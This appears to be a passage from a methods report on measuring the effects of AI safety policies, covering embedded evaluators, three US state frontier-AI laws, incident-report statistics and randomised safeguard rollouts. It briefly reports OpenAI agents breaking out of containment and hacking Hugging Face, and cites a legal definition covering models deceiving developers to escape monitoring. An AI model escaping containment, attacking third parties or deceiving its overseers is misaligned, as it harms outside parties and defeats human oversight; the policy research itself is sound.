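When there are too few companies for statistical analysis, researchers can trace how one decision came about. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI automating research. It then published an updated review reflecting the changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on how the two reviews differ. A researcher could compare the reviews with the report before and after any changes to see which criticisms were followed by a change in the text. That would be good evidence about how the review affected the report,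 but not about how Anthropic trains or releases its models.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see more of what it does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Safety policies are supposed to change these outcomes, but public documents rarely reveal them.

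METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could serve as a baseline for estimating the effect of embedding evaluators. It assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. If METR repeated the assessment in 2027, researchers could compare the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI with those at Google and Meta.

Embedding changes the measure only at the treated companies. Suppose every company has 10 serious problems and METR's earlier access reveals half of them, so it finds 5 at each. Embedding leads a company to fix 2, which leaves 8, but the better access now reveals three-quarters of those, so METR finds 6. At a company without embedded evaluators, it still finds 5. The DiD estimate would therefore be an increase of one problem, although embedding had removed two. To avoid this, a separate team with no embedded access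 would have to repeat the original assessment at all four companies.

Google and Meta may not stay untreated for long. Anthropic mentions a White House accord whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and any company that signed it may already be preparing for such reviews. With four companies and two starting dates, there are only 12 possible assignments, so the lowest possible p-value from a randomization test is 0.083.

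Outsiders may not be able to check the results either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence Anthropic had withheld. Other researchers could use those conclusions as an outcome but couldn't rescore the evidence if METR later changed its method.

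## State laws and safeguards whose evaluation can still be planned

Nobody scored the AI companies before they signed the White House commitments, and much of that baseline is now lost. Researchers still have time to plan evaluations of the new duties that start in January 2027 and January 2028 under state laws on frontier AI developers, and of any safeguard that a company has yet to release.

### Three laws from one template

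California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

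The table is based on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York signing dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
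|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Safety framework (large developers) | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit (large developers) | No | No | January 2028 |
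| First anonymised summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The framework must explain, among other things, how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects model weights and uses outside assessors. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. They too must report incidents.

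SB 53 requires companies to follow the framework they publish but, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, sets no particular standards for its contents. Any effect is therefore likely to appear in companies' disclosures before it appears in the safety of their models.

Researchers should take these details from the statutes, because summaries can be out of date. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes New York's law as setting a threshold of 100 victims and applying only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. But the amended Act has no cost test and, like the other two laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

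### Three states, one group of companies

These laws take effect at different times, in California in 2026 and in New York and Illinois in 2027, but they may also affect the models used in most other states, which a staggered design would count as never treated. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have created a de facto national standard. Illinois Senate Democrats give the makers of ChatGPT and Claude as examples of covered companies, and people in Texas use the same models from these companies as people in Illinois.

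Suppose SB 53 leads companies to make their models safer, and serious incidents fall from 10 to 7 per million users in both California and Texas. Comparing the two states then gives an estimated effect of (7 − 10) − (7 − 10) = 0. Adding the other 48 states would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. State comparisons would become possible if developers withheld models from some states, as Pornhub blocked access to its site in some states in response to age-verification laws.

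Treatment timing still isn't staggered if companies are the units, because every company that was already a large frontier developer came under SB 53 on the same day. All of these companies are therefore already treated when the New York and Illinois laws begin. Those laws change their treatment by shortening the reporting deadline and later adding audits.

Connecticut would be hard to classify in any comparison of states. It adopted whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers but did not require the developers to assess risks or report incidents (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

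### Incident reports that begin with the law

The obvious outcome to study is the number of critical safety incidents that companies report. But no company had to report them to California before 2026, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute every report to the law. Later changes are hard to interpret too, because

reports = incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

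Suppose there are 20 incidents in the first year, companies detect half of them, and they report 60% of those. The state receives 20 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6 reports. In the second year there are 15 incidents, but companies detect 80% and report 75% of those, so the state receives 9 reports. Reports have risen by half even though incidents have fallen by a quarter.

More reports under SB 53 may even mean that the law is working. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Detection also has room to improve, since people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in a study of generative AI cloud services cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

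The legal definition also excludes most harm. A critical safety incident requires one of the following:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

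In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A researcher who relied on data reported under the law could therefore miss one of the most important incidents of its first year.

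Such a narrow definition may produce very few reports. If companies file an average of two a year, there is a 13.5% chance of a year with none even if nothing has changed (e^−2 = 0.135), so a fall to zero would not be good evidence that the law had prevented anything.

All three laws exempt individual incident reports from public-records requests, and the published summaries will be anonymised and aggregated. Researchers may be unable to tell which company had an incident or in which month. Adding the three states' totals could also count the same incident more than once, because a company may have to report it to all three.

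New York's shorter deadline could create a false rise in California's figures. Suppose companies always file on the last permitted day, and from January 2027 they send California a copy of each New York report. That month, California would receive reports on incidents discovered from 17 to 31 December, under the 15-day rule, and from 1 to 28 January, under the 72-hour rule. The reports would cover 43 days of incidents instead of 31, a rise of 39% with no change in safety. Counting incidents by the date they happened would avoid this. The states collect that date but need not publish it.

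### Outcomes to collect before the next deadlines

Researchers need outcomes that somebody measures in the same way before and after each duty begins, whether or not the law requires a report.

| Outcome | Who could collect it | When to secure the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Results on a fixed set of safety tests | Researchers with access to the models | Before companies withdraw models released before SB 53 |
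| Days between a model's release and its safety report | Anyone, from dated documents | Still recoverable from archives |
| Incidents that fit one fixed definition | An independent database | Coding rules by the end of 2026 |
| Time a company takes to discover an incident | The company or an embedded evaluator | By the end of 2026, for New York's 72-hour deadline |
| Quality of internal safety controls | An assessor other than the official auditor | Early 2027, for Illinois's audits |

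Independent databases already cover the years before these laws, although they depend heavily on press reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. They also note that it is unsettled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Researchers should choose a definition and a counting rule before they see the 2027 data, and apply both to earlier years.

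Measurements from late 2026 can provide a baseline for the change to a 72-hour deadline in 2027. They can't provide one for the effect of having a frontier AI law at all, because the companies measured already follow SB 53. Companies may also have begun adjusting to the 72-hour deadline before late 2026, since New York's governor signed the final amendment in March of that year.

Illinois's audits leave more time to collect a baseline, but Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. The baseline should therefore date from early 2027, before most companies could have fixed any weaknesses a trial audit finds.

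Other events will still overlap with the new duties. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California then sued the company in November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). New York's law begins about six weeks after the lawsuit. If OpenAI improves its security in early 2027, the timing alone won't show whether the hack, the lawsuit or the law caused the improvement.

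### Companies above and below $500 million

The states can't provide a comparison group, but the revenue threshold appears to. Researchers could compare large frontier developers with those that pass the computing threshold but have lower revenue. Because the smaller companies also have duties under these laws, the comparison would measure only the effect of the additional duties on large companies.

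Suppose that after SB 53, the share of model releases with a published risk assessment rises from 50% to 80% among large developers and from 20% to 35% among smaller ones. Difference-in-differences gives an estimated effect of 30 − 15 = 15 points. If the law also raised both groups' shares by 10 points, perhaps because customers began to expect these assessments, its full effect on large developers is 15 + 10 = 25 points.

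A narrower comparison would use companies just above and just below $500 million in revenue, which should otherwise be similar. This design, called regression discontinuity, needs many companies near the threshold, but few companies train models this large, and some small AI developers count as large because of their affiliates' revenue.

Companies that cross the threshold later create a staggered rollout. A company whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027, and researchers could compare it with companies still below the threshold. But a company growing that quickly is probably also hiring safety staff and attracting more scrutiny. Companies can anticipate crossing the threshold too, so one with revenue of $400 million and growth of 50% a year has good reason to write its framework early.

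The data will also be uneven between large and smaller developers. New York must publish a list of large developers that have filed disclosure statements, but the RAISE Act requires no such list of smaller frontier developers. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) says the statements are due by 1 January 2027. The Act's civil penalties for failing to report an incident also apply only to large developers, so smaller ones may report fewer incidents even if they have just as many.

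These comparisons are worth making for outcomes such as disclosure, which researchers can observe at every company. Because there are so few companies and they grow so differently, a gap between the groups would be weak evidence of the law's effect.

### Randomising the order of a rollout

A company that introduces a new safeguard can create a much better comparison by randomizing the order in which units receive it. In this approach, called a stepped-wedge design, every unit eventually gets the safeguard.

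Suppose a company plans to introduce a filter for harmful images in 12 regions, three at a time. The first month is a baseline for all of them.

| Month | Regions with the filter | Regions still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 |

In an ordinary staggered rollout, researchers have to assume that early and late regions would have followed parallel trends. Here the draw gives every region the same chance of being in each wave. Averaged over all possible draws, untreated outcomes are therefore the same in every wave g and month t:

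E[Y_it(0) | G_i = g] = E[Y_it(0)]

This holds whether the outcome is the number of reports or its logarithm, so the estimate no longer depends on guessing the scale on which trends are parallel. A single draw can still put three unusually bad regions in the first wave, but the standard error or permutation test accounts for that possibility.

Random timing doesn't prevent spillovers or anticipation, and it doesn't remove the forbidden comparisons from a TWFE regression. Researchers should compare regions that have the filter with those still waiting for it, which is possible in months 2 to 4. These comparisons cover up to three months of exposure for the first wave and give no estimate for the last. If the filter takes longer to affect harm, the company should leave more time between waves. Two months between waves would give the first wave six months of usable comparisons.

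Jonathan Roth and Pedro Sant'Anna, in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2023), show that random timing also allows more precise estimates than difference-in-differences. With one wave and two periods, their estimator is

effect = (difference after the rollout) − β × (difference before it)

Each difference is the average for treated regions minus the average for waiting regions. Difference-in-differences sets β to 1, and a simple comparison of outcomes after the rollout sets it to 0. If the rollout timing is random, the difference before the rollout is zero on average, so any β fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate. The best β depends on how well past outcomes predict later ones.

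Suppose treated regions averaged 22 reports before the filter and 19 after it, while waiting regions averaged 20 in both months. The simple comparison gives −1, and difference-in-differences gives −1 − 2 = −3. If the correlation between one month's reports and the next month's is 0.6 and the spread between regions stays the same, the β that minimises variance is about 0.6, which gives −1 − 0.6 × 2 = −2.2. The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1 + β² − 2β × 0.6, which is 1 for the simple comparison (β = 0), 0.8 for difference-in-differences (β = 1) and 0.64 for β = 0.6. When Roth and Sant'Anna applied their method to a police training programme, it gave confidence intervals up to eight times shorter than those from existing methods.

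There are 12!/(3!)⁴ = 369,600 ways to assign the 12 regions to four waves of three, so a permutation test could give a p-value as low as 0.0000027. Researchers can approximate the p-value well by using a random sample of several thousand assignments instead of all 369,600.

A small effect can be hard to detect even when there are many possible orders. If the change in reports from the baseline month has a standard deviation of 4 across regions, the standard error in month 2 is 4 × √(1/3 + 1/9) = 2.7 reports. A true fall of 3 would often be indistinguishable from chance in that month alone. Combining the three months helps, but less than three independent experiments would, because the same regions appear each time.

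### Waves of regions and waves of accounts

A company could randomise millions of accounts instead of 12 regions, which would make chance differences between the groups tiny. But someone whose account has the filter can open another account or use a friend's.

Suppose two groups of accounts each produce 100 harmful images a week. The filter blocks 40 attempts in the treated group, but users repeat 20 of them successfully from accounts in the waiting group, which don't have the filter yet. The treated group then produces 60 images and the waiting group 120, so the estimated effect is −60. If every account had the filter, users would have no unfiltered account to switch to, and each group would produce 40 fewer images. The experiment therefore overstates the effect of a full rollout by half.

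Moving to another region is harder than switching accounts. If users repeated only 2 of the blocked attempts in another region, a regional comparison would give 60 − 102 = −42, close to the correct answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to match how participants can affect one another. For an image filter, that might mean assigning whole regions, or at least keeping all accounts on one device in the same wave.

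### Who has to wait

The main ethical objection to randomising is that it withholds protection from people who could have had it. This objection is strong when the company could switch the filter on everywhere at once and already has good evidence that it works. But if each region needs reviewers who know the local languages, and the company can train only enough for three regions a month, nine regions must wait regardless of the order. The benefit is also uncertain, because a filter may block people who are asking for help. A staggered start lets the company find out whether this happens before everyone has the filter.

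Limited capacity justifies waves, but it doesn't by itself justify a *random* order, because the company could start where the harm is greatest. Suppose three regions each have 40 harmful incidents a month, the other nine each have 10, and the filter prevents half. If the company starts with the three worst regions, the other nine wait an average of two months after the first wave, and 2 × 9 × 5 = 90 incidents occur that the filter would have prevented. If the order is random, every region waits an average of 1.5 months, and the expected number of preventable incidents is 1.5 × (3 × 20 + 9 × 5) = 157.5. Randomising all 12 regions therefore allows about 68 more incidents.

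The company can avoid this by giving the filter to the three worst regions first and randomising the other nine. That leaves 9!/(3!)³ = 1,680 possible orders, enough for a permutation test. The experiment would then estimate the filter's effect only in the nine less affected regions, and the effect in the worst three may differ. The company could also agree in advance to end the experiment and speed up the rollout if early results showed a large benefit.

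### What to register in advance

Researchers can avoid choosing a method based on its results by publishing a dated plan before they collect the outcomes. Such a plan could specify the following for Illinois's audits and for the image filter with all 12 regions randomised.

| Item | Illinois's audits | Image filter |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand (the exact effect to estimate) | Average effect on large frontier developers in 2028 | Average effect over the 18 region-months in which treated regions have a waiting comparison |
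| Treatment date | 1 January 2028, or a company's first trial audit if earlier | The day the filter starts for everyone in the region |
| Outcome | Share of a fixed list of safety controls that an independent assessor finds in place | Harmful images per 10,000, in a random sample labelled by reviewers who don't know which regions have the filter |
| Comparison group | Frontier developers below the revenue threshold | Regions still waiting in the same month |
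| Sensitivity bound | How far trends would have to diverge to erase the effect | The estimate if users repeated 10% of blocked attempts in waiting regions |

The plan should also cover what happens if the treatment changes partway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises fixing the model version during a trial, and the company can likewise keep the same version of the filter until the last comparison month. Researchers cannot keep a law fixed in this way. On 18 November 2026, California announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards take effect during 2028, they will apply to the same companies as Illinois's audits. The plan could therefore end the main analysis on the day before any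 new California duty begins and report later months separately as the combined effect of both states' requirements.
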